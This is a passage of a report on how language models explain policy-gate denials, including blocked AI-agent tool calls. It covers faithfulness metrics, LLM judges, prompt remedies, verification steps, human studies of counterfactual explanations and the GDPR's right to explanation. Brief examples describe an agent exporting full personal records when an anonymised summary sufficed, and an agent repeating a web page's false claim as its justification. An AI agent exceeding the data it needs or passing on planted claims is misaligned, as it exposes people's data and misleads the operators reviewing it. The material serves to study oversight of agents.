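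The models' results fit this account. Gemma-3-12B gave a reason from the trace in 88% of its explanations and recourse in 23%. Gemma-4-31B gave such a reason less often (80%) but recourse much more often (97%). Fidelity still had some value in only one rule system, Cedar's GitHub policy, whose reasons share a fact. Its AUROC there was 0.78.

More elaborate checks of correctness fail too. In an earlier companion paper, *Content Determination Is the Faithfulness Bottleneck*, for the 2026 International Natural Language Generation Conference, Arunkumar V proposed a measure called causal recall. It is the share of a reason that an explanation covers, calculated for the reason it covers best, so an explanation that gives one complete reason gets full marks even if it omits other reasons. Of 17,859 explanations with full marks, 37% left the requester denied.

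The number of reasons an explanation covers is a better guide to whether it gives recourse. Explanations that covered one reason in full gave recourse 49% of the time, hardly more than those that covered none (48%), but those that covered two or more gave it 75% of the time. This is partly true by definition, because an explanation that covers every reason must give recourse if recourse exists. Still, it shows that an operator doing a quick check should count the reasons left out as well as verify the ones given.

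Santillana (2026), in *Precision Is Not Faithfulness*, found a similar weakness in explanations of Formula 1 strategy decisions. Many tests of faithfulness check only whether each stated claim is true, so a model can score well by saying very little. The race data made it possible to list every fact that mattered to a decision, and Santillana found that the frontier model with the most accurate claims mentioned fewer than half of those facts. That model ranked last once the score also counted omissions.

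### Asking another model to judge

An operator might have a second language model review each explanation before anyone sees it. Arunkumar V gave three models the case, the policy, the requester's fixed goal and an explanation, and asked for ratings from 1 to 5. One question was whether the reasons were true. Another was whether the gate would allow the request if the person changed exactly the facts named. Each judge rated 2,800 explanations. These are the AUROCs for picking out the explanations that gave recourse:

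| Judge | Are the reasons true? | Would acting on it work? |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna | 0.62 | 0.97 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.57 | 0.92 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.56 | 0.67 |

When asked about truth, the judges gave 84% to 89% of explanations a 4 or a 5. Most of the explanations did give true reasons, so these ratings were often right, but they were of little use for finding the explanations that would fail. Two of the judges were very good at finding those when asked the second question.

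Ratings of overall quality also did well, with AUROCs from 0.84 to 0.95, but the judges gave them right after the question about outcomes. When GPT-6 Luna answered each question separately, its AUROC for quality fell from 0.94 to 0.89. An operator who uses a judge should therefore ask it directly whether the advice would work. The operator should first test the judge on cases with known answers, since only the exact check revealed that Qwen3.8-27B was much worse at this than the other two.

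Judges did worse on a related task in *RGDT-Bench* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2026). There, the model makes the decision itself and justifies it using policy documents, contracts, administrative rules or the rules for basketball transactions. In one example, two answers correctly reject a claim. The first says the deadline had passed, although the claimant had a valid waiver. The second acknowledges the waiver and rejects the claim because the policy doesn't cover the loss.

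Six models wrote 86,784 answers, and a program compared the grounds each answer stated with those the source required: the right rules, a judgement on each condition, evidence for those judgements, and a correct combination of them. On average, 40.2% of the correct answers had incomplete justifications; the rate was 24.8% for the best model and 76.7% for the worst. Zhao and colleagues checked 360 labels by hand and found that the automatic labels missed about a fifth of the complete justifications, so the true average is probably lower.

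None of 17 existing evaluators was good at telling complete justifications from incomplete ones among the correct answers, and the best had an AUROC of only 0.58. GPT-5.6 Sol reached 0.70 over all answers but 0.53 among the correct ones, which suggests that it was mostly detecting wrong decisions. A model that Zhao and colleagues trained on their own labels reached 0.69, which is too low for an operator to rely on.

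The difference from GPT-6 Luna's 0.97 probably comes from the task. Judging completeness requires noticing that something is missing, while a judge of recourse is given a specific change and can look for a rule that would still deny the request. Arunkumar V also found that 23% of the recourse-valid explanations were incomplete, so the two properties are distinct.

*Automated Testing of LLM-Based Post Hoc Explainers Using Model Checking* (Gross and Spieker, 2026) describes an exact test for language models that explain an agent's moves in an uncertain environment. A model checker, which is a program that examines every state a system can reach, calculated the best possible chance of reaching the goal from each state and how each available action would affect that chance. Gross and Spieker then asked three open models about facts that any explanation of a move would depend on, such as which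 action is best or whether the goal is still reachable.

Across seven small environments, Qwen3.5 passed 85% of the tests, Gemma 4 31B passed 70%, and Gemma 3 1B passed 43%, below the 51% for random answers. Good results in one environment did not carry over to others. Qwen3.5 averaged 0.99 on the wolf, goat and cabbage river-crossing puzzle but 0.59 on scheduling jobs. One of the hardest questions was whether a group of states included a dead end, a state from which the goal cannot be reached. The equivalent for a gate is a denial that no available change can reverse, so it would be unwise to let a model decide by itself that a requester has no way to get approval.

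Passing these tests is a minimum requirement, since a model could answer every question correctly and still write a poor explanation. Gross and Spieker ran each test only once and wrote the environment descriptions by hand. They warn that different wording could shift the scores.

### What improves the explanations

Arunkumar V compared several remedies on three of the small models. The table gives the share of explanations with recourse validity, for denials with several reasons:

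| Prompt | Qwen3-14B | Gemma-3-12B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic: two to four sentences for the audit log | 40% | 23% | 31% |
| Ask exactly what the person would need to change | 34% | 25% | 29% |
| Address the requester, at any length | 59% | 37% | 53% |
| Ask for every rule that causes the denial | 79% | 84% | 55% |
| Supply the smallest repair | 90% | 79% | 58% |
| Supply every reason | 98% | 99.7% | 87% |

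Asking the model what to change made almost no difference, although it seems the most direct way to request recourse. If a model identifies only one reason for the block, its advice will address that reason.

Asking for every rule improved all 14 open models that had started below 90%, by 14 to 61 percentage points. It also made the explanations longer and less precise. The 11 small open models cited 4.6 facts on average, up from 3.3, and for ten of them a larger share of those facts was irrelevant to the denial.

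Writing to the requester instead of the log raised the rate by an average of 14 points for nine of the small models. Most of the increase seems to come from the extra length. When three models wrote to the requester but kept to four sentences, their rates stayed within about four points of their rates with the basic prompt. An operator who limits explanations to a sentence or two for readability may therefore be causing the model to omit the second reason.

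Reasoning before answering raised the rates of four open models from between 40% and 77% to between 89% and 99%. On the hardest cases, those with four or more reasons, their rates were still only 62% to 94%. Combining reasoning with the request for every rule, which was tested on two of these models, brought them to 84% and 90% on those cases. On the same cases, running at high effort raised Claude Sonnet 5.5 from 76% to 93%, but Claude Haiku 4.5 only from 76% to 78%.

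Supplying the computed reasons worked best for all three models in the table. It also worked better than supplying the smallest repair, perhaps because every fact in a smallest repair is necessary, so an explanation that omits one fails. A full list of reasons usually contains several possible repairs, so an explanation that omits one reason may still include a complete repair.

In text generation research, "content determination" means choosing what to say, as opposed to how to say it. These results support the claim in the companion paper's title. Even small models can put the right reasons into words fairly reliably, but they often choose the wrong reasons to mention.

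### Advice carried out as written

Recourse validity doesn't test the changes that an explanation recommends, so Arunkumar V also had a model extract those changes and ran the rules with exactly those changes applied.

When the prompt asked three small models what the person should change, 81% to 86% of their explanations proposed something definite, so vagueness was not the main reason for the low success rate mentioned earlier (17% to 21%). The advice worked 59% to 64% of the time when the explanation had recourse validity and at most 2% of the time when it did not.

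Supplying the smallest repair raised the success rate to between 30% and 69%. The rate probably wasn't higher partly because the prompt named each fact to change and its current value, but not the new value. For instance, a model told that the aid programme's enrolment status was the problem still had to work out from the rules which status would qualify. An operator can easily supply the new value too.

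The share of explanations written to the requester that gave working advice ranged from 8% to 56% across 13 models, including two frontier models. Nobody has checked the extraction of proposed changes by hand, so these figures are less reliable than those for recourse validity.

Arunkumar V also tested whether six language models, acting as readers, could work out a repair themselves. The models saw 120 denials and chose which facts they would change. They chose enough facts in 1% to 4% of trials when given one correct reason, and in 11% to 96%, depending on the model, when given every reason. A model got credit for choosing the right facts regardless of what new values it would have given them. The results also aren't direct evidence about people, who might suspect a second reason or be less patient with a long list.

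### The same problem with agents' tool calls

The rule systems discussed so far cover documents, computing clusters and public benefits. For agents, the closest evidence comes from GlassGate, the synthetic gate with eight blocking rules. Arunkumar V drew 100 blocked calls with two to four reasons each and asked models to explain them under three prompts. The first prompt included the correct statement that the first matching rule decides. The second replaced this with the statement that every matching rule applies and their order has no meaning. The third added a request to name every rule that applies.

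| Model | Gives at least one full reason (first prompt) | Recourse: first match decides | Recourse: order has no meaning | Recourse: name every rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 79% | 49% | 45% | 90% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 75% | 54% | 66% | 99% |
| Qwen3-14B | 91% | 50% | 89% | 99.5% |
| Phi-4-14B | 97% | 67% | 94% | 99.9% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 99% | 78% | 88% | 97% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 99% | 75% | 100% | 100% |

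With the first prompt, Haiku gave the reason belonging to the rule that fired first in 95% of its explanations, as the prompt implied it should. That reason accurately describes how the gate reached its decision, but a quarter of Haiku's explanations still gave no recourse. When Haiku was told to ignore the rule order, every explanation gave recourse, although the gate's decisions were the same. An operator with a first-match gate should therefore tell the model to treat the rules as independent when it writes for a requester, provided that no earlier "allow" rule could change the result. GlassGate meets this condition because its only "allow" rule comes last.

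When there were four or more reasons, these models did much better on GlassGate than on the other systems, whose reasons overlap less. A company whose rules overlap little would probably get results closer to those for public benefits.

The open models also cited some rules more than others. When an explanation gave only one reason, all five most often cited the rule against writing to unknown domains, which did not fire first in any of the 100 cases. When that rule and the one against bulk financial exports by interns moved to the middle of the list, Gemma-3-12B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-14B still cited those two most often. These three models also gave the same reason as each other in 73% to 82% of cases, about twice the rate expected by chance. Asking a second model to explain the block is therefore a poor way to find a missing reason, since it will probably leave out the same one.

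### Whether a model can find the reasons itself

In the GlassGate tests above, the models could read the rules. Arunkumar and colleagues tested whether models could find a reason by experiment, without seeing the rules. A model received one request and its decision. It had up to 30 turns to submit altered requests to the gate or ask whether a set of facts was sufficient. It then had to name a minimal sufficient reason.

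Claude Haiku 4.5 succeeded in 58% of 120 cases. Adding a one-sentence instruction to drop any fact whose removal left the decision the same raised this to 75%. Claude Sonnet 5 stayed at about 50%, mainly because it broke the required answer format in 55 cases. The deletion algorithm described earlier gets every case right.

Arunkumar and colleagues then trained a small model to imitate that algorithm. It found an exact reason in 92% of GlassGate cases, but in only 48% on three public policies it had not seen. Its answers there were sufficient 94% of the time, so its usual mistake was to include facts that weren't needed. Haiku, with the extra sentence and no special training, got all 47 of the same cases right, so a capable model may do well on a small policy. But an operator who has the rules can run the algorithm itself, which doesn't make these mistakes, or use a method that lists every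 reason instead of one.

### Compute, word, test

Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026), in *From Plausible to Actionable*, warn that a model that puts a correct technical explanation into plain language may leave out causes, overstate them or invent them. Theirs is an opinion paper, but the safeguards it recommends, which are constrained prompts, a fixed output format and a verification step, fit the test results well. For a gate with written rules, an operator could combine them as follows:

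1. Compute every reason for the denial from the rules, with the goal features fixed, and choose a repair. For the auditor's file, the reasons are {data} and {rows, approval}, and the repair is to anonymise the data and get a signature.
2. Give the model all the reasons and the repair, including the new value of each fact, and have it write the explanation.
3. Have a second model, which sees only the explanation and the list of possible facts and values, extract the facts cited and the changes advised.
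4. Check that the cited facts include at least one from every reason and none from outside the reasons.
5. Apply the advised changes, and no others, to a copy of the request and run the gate's rules on it. If the result is a denial, or if a change alters the goal, have the model try again. After a second failure, send a fixed template filled in with the computed reasons and repair.

Steps 4 and 5 catch different mistakes. Suppose the model writes: "This file contains personal data, and nobody has signed an approval for its 5,000 rows. Please have the data team anonymise it, then resubmit." This explanation passes step 4 because it cites facts from both reasons, but it fails step 5 because it only advises anonymising the data, and Rule 2 would still block the file.

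The second model in step 3 must not see the computed repair, or it might fill in a change that the explanation left out. It will still make some mistakes. In 2% to 8% of cases in Arunkumar V's tests, the extractor missed a fact that the explanation named word for word. That error would only cause an unnecessary redraft. It is more serious if the model finds a fact that isn't in the explanation, because a bad explanation would then pass. For important decisions, the operator can print the computed repair as a list below the model's text, so that the requester gets correct advice whatever the model wrote.

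Nobody has yet tested the whole procedure. Arunkumar V tested supplying computed reasons and executing advice, but did not send failed explanations back for another attempt. The results come from simplified rules in a preprint, and others have not yet replicated them.

The procedure also needs a separate branch for denials that no available change can reverse, which the operator can identify in step 1. The operator should then instruct the model to state this, and step 5 should check whether the explanation advises any change. Arunkumar V did not measure how often models write that nothing an applicant can change will help.

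## What operators gain from an explanation, and how much to disclose

An explanation that passes every check in that procedure can still be unsuitable for its reader. The requester wants to get the file sent, while the operator may have to decide whether to send it despite the rules. The company may also want to withhold parts of its policy from some of the people who ask.

### One denial, four readers

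The operator could receive this explanation of the blocked transfer: "Rules 1 and 2 each block this transfer of 5,000 rows of personal data to an outside auditor. It would pass with anonymised data and a manager's signature. The agent exported the full records at step 2, although an anonymised summary was available." The operator can then correct the agent, correct the policy or approve the transfer as an exception. The explanation is enough to start on either correction, but an operator considering an exception also needs to know what could go wrong.

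Older Microsoft guidance on writing security messages lists questions the person deciding will have, including what the secure choice would prevent, what is likely to happen after the insecure choice, what the worst outcome is, and whether a mistake can be fixed later. For the auditor's file, the explanation to the operator could add, "If you refuse, the audit may be late. If you approve, customers' personal data will leave the company and you can't recall it." The operator should also be able to see afterwards whether the file was sent. *Even Experts Deserve Usable Security* includes this kind of feedback in its guidelines for security interfaces.

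The requester needs the repair steps in the right order: "This file contains personal data, and nobody has signed for its 5,000 rows. The data team can anonymise it in about an hour, and a manager can then sign the new version, which takes about a day. If you need it today, an analyst can cut the anonymised file to 500 rows so that it doesn't need a signature."

An agent has to know whether to stop, ask someone or change its plan. For example, it could receive this message: "Stop this transfer. Don't split the file or change the recipient. Ask the requester whether the anonymised summary by postcode would be enough. If so, export and send that." The runs that AttriGuard blocked by mistake showed that a general warning gives an agent much less guidance.

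Someone who audits the gate months later needs a record with enough detail to rerun the decision: "Request 4182, 5 October 2026, 14:02, policy version 12. Outside address (from the call), personal data (from the data catalogue), 5,000 rows (from the file), no approval (from the approvals system). Rules 1 and 2 matched. Denied, no override." This record would be a poor message to send to a requester.

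### What happened when people used explanations

Researchers rarely test counterfactual explanations on people. *Designing User-Centric Metrics for Evaluation of Counterfactual Explanations* (2025) cites a survey in which only 21% of studies evaluated a counterfactual method with users, and only 7% compared different methods in user tests.

*Counterfactual Explanations May Not Be the Best Algorithmic Recourse Approach* (Upadhyay, Lakkaraju and Gajos, 2025) reports three such comparisons. Participants recruited online acted as career counsellors for fictional students who had failed to get internships. Each student's CV rated four skills from zero to five stars, and each course added one star to a skill. Participants chose up to four courses from a three-semester timetable. The student had to succeed on the next application and reapply as soon as possible, because they were struggling to pay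 rent and might have to leave college.

The rejection letter contained either a counterfactual, which showed a CV that would have succeeded, or reason codes, which ranked the three skills that mattered most. Reason codes are already common in credit scoring. The algorithm that produced these explanations did not take the timetable into account. The courses the letter suggested fitted into two semesters in some tasks but took three in others, where a different choice would have taken two.

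Two further experiments compared reason codes with bars showing how much each skill mattered, and then with a pair of counterfactuals. About 100 people remained in each experiment after Upadhyay and colleagues excluded those who failed attention checks. In the table, the figure for reason codes comes second in each pair:

| Format compared with reason codes | Applications accepted | Semesters needed when the timetable fitted the advice | Semesters needed when it didn't |
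|---|---|---|---|
| One counterfactual | 78.5% / 77.2% | 2.00 / 2.08 | 2.90 / 2.47 |
| Importance bars | 81.0% / 79.2% | 2.09 / 2.06 | 2.62 / 2.52 |
| Two counterfactuals | 88.1% / 72.3% | 2.00 / 2.01 | 2.95 / 2.36 |

A single counterfactual did not significantly raise the acceptance rate. When it conflicted with the timetable, it delayed students by almost half a semester on average, a large effect (r = 0.61, where 0.5 usually counts as large). Most participants given the counterfactual followed it closely, whereas those given reason codes more often looked for courses that started sooner.

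Two counterfactuals increased acceptances considerably (r = 0.51). When only one of the two fitted the timetable, they also led to faster plans than reason codes did (2.13 semesters against 2.34, r = 0.44). When neither fitted, the delay was even larger than with a single counterfactual (r = 0.75). These averages include only successful applications.

The success of reason codes probably depends on the internship decision being a weighted sum of skills, in which an extra star in one skill could make up for a missing star in another. Most written rules for a gate don't allow such trades. For example, anonymising a file more thoroughly doesn't make up for a missing signature. Reason codes would therefore probably help a requester less.

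The timetable problem applies to gates, because a gate usually has no access to the requester's deadline. The pair of counterfactuals failed when both described slow routes and the letter left out a faster one. The auditor's file has only two repairs once the destination is fixed, so the operator can avoid that omission by listing both.

Other studies suggest letting people choose. According to *From Universal to Individualized Actionability* (2026), people generally see counterfactuals as more actionable than lists of important features, but a counterfactual that doesn't fit the user's needs may be worse than such a list. People also preferred personalised plans to generic ones and were more satisfied when they could state their preferences. An operator could ask for the requester's deadline before recommending a repair.

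### Reasons, repairs and "even if"

*From Facts to Foils* (Trapp, Sadeghi and Vogelsang, 2025) studies a system more like a gate with written rules. In a smart building, rules with fixed priorities control devices such as lamps, doors and blinds. The software finds changes that would have produced the outcome the user expected, discards those the user can't make if better ones exist, and ranks the rest. The ranking depends on how many changes are needed, how recent and unusual the events were, and how many other devices would be affected.

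In one study, 17 people recruited through personal contacts saw six scenes in which a device did something unexpected. For each scene, they ranked a causal explanation, a counterfactual explanation and no explanation. Neither kind of explanation was a clear favourite. Causal explanations came first slightly more often than counterfactual ones, but they also came last more often. People tended to prefer causal explanations under time pressure, and counterfactual ones when they wanted to change the situation and could do so.

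Participants rated the language of the causal explanations much higher than that of the counterfactuals (4.24 on average against 2.94), but rated the content of the counterfactuals slightly higher (3.65 against 3.53). With 17 people and no significance tests, the difference in content could easily be chance. The larger gap in language may come partly from the template. For example, one counterfactual said the blinds would have closed fully "if the plant lights were not off", when "turn on the plant lights" would have been easier to follow. Requesters may therefore find a repair clearer when it is written as an instruction, after a sentence giving the reason.

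Gajcin's doctoral thesis, *Counterfactual and Semifactual Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (Trinity College Dublin, 2025), tested explanations of agents that learn by trial and error. Counterfactual methods usually look for a situation that resembles the actual one but leads to a different action. Gajcin's method, RACCER, also accounts for how many actions separate the two situations, how likely the agent is to take them, and how reliably they lead to the new outcome. In a user study set in a simple grid world, RACCER's counterfactuals helped people understand the agent better than an earlier method's did. The study compared two ways of choosing counterfactuals, so it doesn't show that counterfactuals are better than other kinds of explanation.

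The thesis also covers semifactuals, which describe a change that would have left the outcome the same. In a farming example, the fruit would have weighed no more even with more rain. People rated Gajcin's semifactuals highly, but the study found no significant effect on their understanding of the agent compared with a baseline.

A semifactual might still help with an overdetermined denial, where it can warn against a repair that won't work: "Even with a signature, the gate would have denied this file, because it contains personal data." Gajcin's study did not test that use. A requester who has the full repair may not need the warning, but an operator about to ask a manager for a signature might.

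### Plausible explanations and repeated reviews

People do not always prefer the explanations that help them most. Each experiment by Upadhyay and colleagues compared reason codes with another format, and about three-quarters of participants preferred the other format, even though reason codes led to faster plans when the timetable didn't fit the advice. People who liked counterfactuals praised them for being specific. A company that chooses explanations by asking operators which they prefer could therefore pick the less helpful format, so it should also measure what operators decide after reading them.

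One danger is over-reliance, which means accepting a system's output when it is wrong. Explanations can make this more or less likely. Upadhyay and colleagues cite a study by Lee and Chew in which clinical experts and laypeople relied less on wrong AI assessments of a physical condition when given counterfactuals than when given feature-based explanations. They also cite research in which judges at first misread counterfactual explanations of pre-trial risk scores and eventually ignored them.

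These studies didn't involve operators reviewing an agent's blocked calls. In that setting, the agent may give a plausible but wrong explanation. For example, it may repeat a web page's false claim that the auditor needs complete records by noon. The operator's screen should therefore separate the facts the gate checked from the agent's stated reason for sending the file.

Even a good explanation takes time to read. Suppose the gate sends 200 calls a day to an operator, who ought to refuse two of them. At three minutes each, the reviews take ten hours. At 15 seconds each, they take 50 minutes, but the operator has little chance of noticing a problem. Someone who approved all 200 without reading them would still be right 99% of the time, so the company should track how many of the bad calls its reviewers catch. It can measure this by occasionally adding harmless imitations of bad calls.

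Repetition may also make the response automatic. *Things that Make us Stupid*, a set of lecture slides, describes British train guards who rang a bell twice to signal that a train could leave. Drivers became so used to the signal that they pulled away as soon as they heard it. This is only an anecdote, but an operator who clicks "approve" 198 times a day could easily form a similar habit.

Explanations can reduce the workload if the company uses them to group reviews. If 150 of the 200 calls have the same reason and the operator is always right to approve them, the company can write a narrow permit for that case. At three minutes each, the remaining 50 reviews take two and a half hours, and one in 25 of those calls should be refused, compared with one in 100 before.

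### What an explanation reveals about the policy

A reason usually reveals more of a policy than a repair does. If the requester learns that personal data and an outside address are enough for a denial, they know the gate's decision on four of the 16 possible requests. If they learn only that it would allow this file with anonymised data and a signature, they know its decision on one new request.

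| Message to the requester | Enough to get the file sent? | What it reveals |
|---|---|---|
| "Denied by policy" | no | nothing beyond the denial |
| "Anonymise the data and get a signature" | yes | one request that would pass |
| The same, or "anonymise the data and cut it to 500 rows" | yes, with a choice of wait | two requests that would pass |
| The text of both rules | yes, if the requester can work out the repair | the exact conditions, including the 1,000-row limit |

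According to Upadhyay and colleagues, organisations have two main reasons to limit what they disclose. They may regard the decision rule as proprietary, and they worry that applicants will game it. Someone with enough counterfactuals could even reconstruct the rule. A gate's operator has the same concerns, and also has to consider that an attacker who controls some of what the agent reads may be able to learn what the gate returns to the agent.

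Secrecy gives limited protection, though, because anyone who can submit requests learns something from each decision, even without an explanation. The company can protect the policy whether or not the gate explains its denials by limiting repeated attempts and setting alerts for when someone keeps resubmitting variations of a denied call. It can then tell ordinary requesters how to fix a denied call without relying on their ignorance of the rules.

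### A second policy for feedback

*Know Why Your Access Was Denied* (Kapadia and Sampemane, 2004) proposed using a separate policy to control disclosure. Its framework, Know, was designed for systems where access may depend on changing conditions such as the time of day or the temperature of a room. A "meta-policy" sets out what the system must keep confidential, and Know generates only feedback that the meta-policy permits.

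Know represents the access policy as an ordered binary decision diagram, a compact graph that tests yes-or-no facts in a fixed order until it reaches "allow" or "deny". It uses cost functions to help choose relevant advice on how to get access. For the auditor's file, such a system could look for the lowest-cost path to "allow" that doesn't reveal a protected fact.

Suppose the company doesn't want requesters to know that the row count matters. The system can still advise them to anonymise the file and get a signature. If the signature requirement is also confidential, the system can't offer a complete repair, because every repair must change the row count or the approval. It should refer the requester to the operator instead of giving only the part of the repair that the meta-policy permits.

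By the hitting-set argument, if the goal is fixed, the system can disclose a complete repair exactly when every reason for the denial includes at least one fact that the requester is allowed to both see and change. An operator can check past denials against this condition before deciding to keep a fact confidential.

Hiding more of a policy can quickly reduce the number of denials for which a system can offer advice. Chowdary and Sural tested this with EXTree, which can hide facts from particular readers, by concealing a growing share of the conditions in a synthetic policy. EXTree found advice for every denial in the test when 80% of the conditions were visible, but for only 59% of denials at 60% visibility, 13% at 40%, and none at 30% or below. As more conditions were hidden, the advice it did find also involved more difficult changes.

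### Showing the rules to administrators only

Some products decide what to disclose by the reader's role. Fordefi's *Understand Policy Decisions*, documentation for a system that handles cryptocurrency transactions, describes an explanation page that only administrators can open. It lists the policy's rules in order and gives each one a status:

- *Matched* means that the rule decided the outcome.
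- *Unmatched* means that at least one of its conditions failed.
- *Skipped* means that an earlier rule had already matched.
- *Indeterminate* means that the system couldn't check a condition, for example because a price was unavailable.

A panel beside the list shows the values the policy used, such as the recipient and the amount, so an administrator can see whether the rule was wrong or the system misread the transaction. The administrator can open the rule to edit it, but changes need approval from a quorum of administrators. Administrators can also preview the decision and its explanation before a transaction goes ahead.

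Traders can't see the rules or the explanation. A trader whose transaction is blocked can send an administrator a link to the explanation. This keeps the policy confidential, but the trader can't start on a repair until an administrator replies, and each question adds to the administrators' workload. Showing traders a short repair, when the meta-policy allows it, would avoid many of these exchanges.

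Like other first-match records, the page can leave out a second reason for the block. For the auditor's file, it would mark Rule 1 as matched and Rule 2 as skipped. Fordefi provides explanations only for transactions whose policy hasn't changed since the decision, so an auditor working after a policy change would need a separate record with the old policy version.

### Why benefit applicants should get every reason

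Secrecy is harder to justify for public benefits because eligibility rules are usually public, so a complete explanation reveals little that an applicant couldn't look up. Leaving out a reason can also waste the applicant's time and money. Under Arunkumar V's simplified benefit rules, when a denial had several reasons, knowing only one was rarely enough to get it reversed.

Applicants also need to know every reason for a decision to challenge it effectively. In the earlier housing example, the explanation mentioned the family's assets but not its home. If the family wins its appeal by proving that the agency overvalued the assets, it still can't get housing, and it has had no chance to dispute the agency's claim about the home.

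A long list may discourage people, especially if they can't change most of the facts on it. The agency can make the list easier to use by putting the changeable facts first and saying clearly when no change would help. It may have good reason to keep some methods confidential, such as how it detects false documents, but it can still tell applicants every eligibility condition it believes they failed.

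## The law on explaining automated decisions, applied to blocked actions

The law usually requires a public agency to give reasons when it refuses someone a benefit, but it usually doesn't require a company to explain why it blocked its own agent's file transfer. The duty to explain a block depends first on whether the block amounts to a decision about a person. Laws also differ in what they require, so an explanation that satisfies one may not satisfy another.

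### When a blocked action is a decision about a person

In the European Union, the main test is in Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which covers decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal effects on a person or affect them in a similarly significant way. The regulation's examples are the automatic refusal of an online credit application and recruitment without human involvement.

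A gate that stops an agent from deleting a file on a company server makes no such decision. Neither does the gate that blocked the auditor's file. That file describes customers, but the denial doesn't affect them and only delays the requester. If the company counted each employee's blocked requests and automatically cut the bonuses of those with the most, then even if no single block was a decision about a person, the bonus cut would be.

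A blocked benefit payment is a much clearer case, because the applicant may have a legal right to the money and may depend on it. Refunds fall in between. A customer who returns a faulty €900 laptop probably has a legal claim, so automatically refusing the refund is likely to qualify. Refusing a €5 goodwill voucher probably isn't significant enough.

A decision can still fall under Article 22 when a person is added at the end of the process. *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects*, a briefing by the law firm Arthur Cox, describes a 2023 ruling by the EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. The court held that a credit score is itself an automated decision if another company "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to give someone a contract. The same reasoning might apply to a gate's risk score if a clerk confirms nearly every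 refusal without further checks. If the clerk examines each case and often overturns the gate's refusals, the decision is no longer solely automated.

### The dispute over a right to explanation

Article 22 prohibits these decisions unless they are necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or made with the person's explicit consent. In the contract and consent cases, the person can demand human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. When a statute authorises the decision, as it often will for public benefits, it must provide suitable safeguards. Article 15(1)(h) also lets the person ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved".

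Neither article mentions an explanation of the decision. That phrase appears only in recital 71, which is part of the regulation's introductory text. Courts use recitals to interpret the articles, but recitals aren't binding by themselves. In 2017, Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Luciano Floridi argued that the GDPR therefore contains no right to have an individual decision explained.

Wachter and colleagues repeated the argument in the paper that proposed searching for the nearest case with a different outcome. Articles 13 and 14 require an organisation to give notice of "the logic involved" before it processes the data, when there is no decision to explain yet. Article 15 uses the same words, so they argued that it too requires only a general account of how the system works. They also relied on guidance from Europe's data protection authorities, which described Article 15 as covering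 the expected consequences of processing "rather than an explanation of a particular decision".

Other scholars disagreed. Bryce Goodman and Seth Flaxman had already written in 2016 that the regulation would in effect create a right to explanation. Andrew Selbst and Julia Powles argued that information is "meaningful" only if it helps people exercise their rights, and a person who wants to contest a refusal needs to know why it happened.

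Both sides wanted people to receive explanations. Wachter and colleagues thought the law offered too little, so they proposed that organisations give counterfactuals for every automated decision, favourable or not, even when a person was partly involved in the decision or its effects were minor.

### What the Court of Justice decided in 2025

The CJEU's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) settled much of this dispute. A mobile phone operator had refused a customer, CK, a €10-a-month contract on the basis of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. When CK asked for an explanation, Dun & Bradstreet told her that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting" and supplied a score that showed very good credit standing, but neither explained the refusal.

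The Court reasoned that the right is meant to help people contest decisions, which they can't properly do without understanding the reasons for them. Article 15(1)(h) therefore gives them "a genuine right to an explanation" of both how the mechanism works and the result. This contradicts the view that Article 15 covers only the system in general. The Court still tied the right to automated decisions of the kind described in Article 22, a limit that Wachter and colleagues had stressed.

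An expert appointed by the Vienna court had proposed that Dun & Bradstreet disclose at least CK's data, the mathematical formula, the value it gave her for each factor, and the ranges within which different data received the same value. To let her check these, the company would also have had to supply other scores from the six months before and after hers.

The Court instead requires the organisation to explain the "procedure and principles actually applied", briefly and in plain language, so that the person can understand which of their personal data it used. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step satisfies this requirement. The organisation must explain the system however complex it is.

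Under the judgment, the national court "could" find it sufficient, for profiling like that in CK's case, to tell her how far different personal data would have changed the result. This allows courts to accept a counterfactual explanation, but it doesn't require organisations to give one or guarantee that one will be enough. The CJEU's press office wrote in *Automated credit assessment* (2025), a non-binding press release, that people must be able to understand which of their data were used and how.

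Dun & Bradstreet had argued that trade secrets excused it from disclosing anything more. The Court held that an organisation can't decide this itself. It has to give the allegedly secret information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests and decides how much the person may see. The same applies to other people's personal data. Austrian law had generally denied access when it would compromise a trade secret, and the Court held that the GDPR doesn't permit such a rule. An operator who keeps a policy confidential can therefore expect to have to show it to a regulator or a court.

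### Testing a counterfactual against the GDPR

Suppose a city's agent proposes paying a resident €600 in housing support. The gate blocks the payment for two independent reasons: the resident's savings of €12,000 exceed the €10,000 limit, and the population register lists the resident's address as outside the city. The city writes to the resident: "We would have paid if your savings had been €10,000 or less and your registered address had been in the city. Either problem alone was enough to stop the payment."

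A court could well accept this explanation under the 2025 judgment, because it identifies the two pieces of personal data that decided the case and shows the resident how different values would have changed the result. Its second sentence matters for an appeal, because the resident would have to dispute both facts.

However, if the gate also used the resident's age and household size, the letter omits them because changing them would have made no difference. The Court's standard covers the data the organisation used, which includes more than the data that would reverse the decision. The city should list the other data too and make clear that they didn't cause the refusal.

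The resident also can't tell from the letter whether the facts are right. The register may have been out of date if they moved into the city last month. The Court pointed out that people's right to check their data comes from a different part of Article 15, which gives them access to the data. The letter would be more useful if it included the address on record, its source and the date the gate read it.

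Finally, a counterfactual takes the rule as given. The resident may believe that the savings limit excludes compensation for an injury, and that €3,000 of their savings came from such compensation. To argue this, they need to know the rule's legal basis and how the city calculated the €12,000. Wachter and colleagues treated understanding a decision, contesting it and getting a better result next time as separate aims, and this letter mostly helps with the last.

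The explanation must describe the principles "actually applied", so when a gate uses a language model, a fluent account of the refusal isn't enough if it omits whatever drove the decision. In CK's case, the Court held that Dun & Bradstreet had to explain how it reached the result it had really used, which seemed to differ from the one it had reported to her. An operator who passes on a model's account of a refusal without testing it also risks reporting something other than the actual basis for the decision.

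### The AI Act's duties and their new dates

The EU's AI Act of 2024 applies most of its relevant duties to "high-risk" systems. Its Annex III lists the uses that can make a system high-risk, including decisions by public authorities on eligibility for essential benefits, and assessments of people's creditworthiness. Ordinary shop refunds and internal file transfers aren't on the list.

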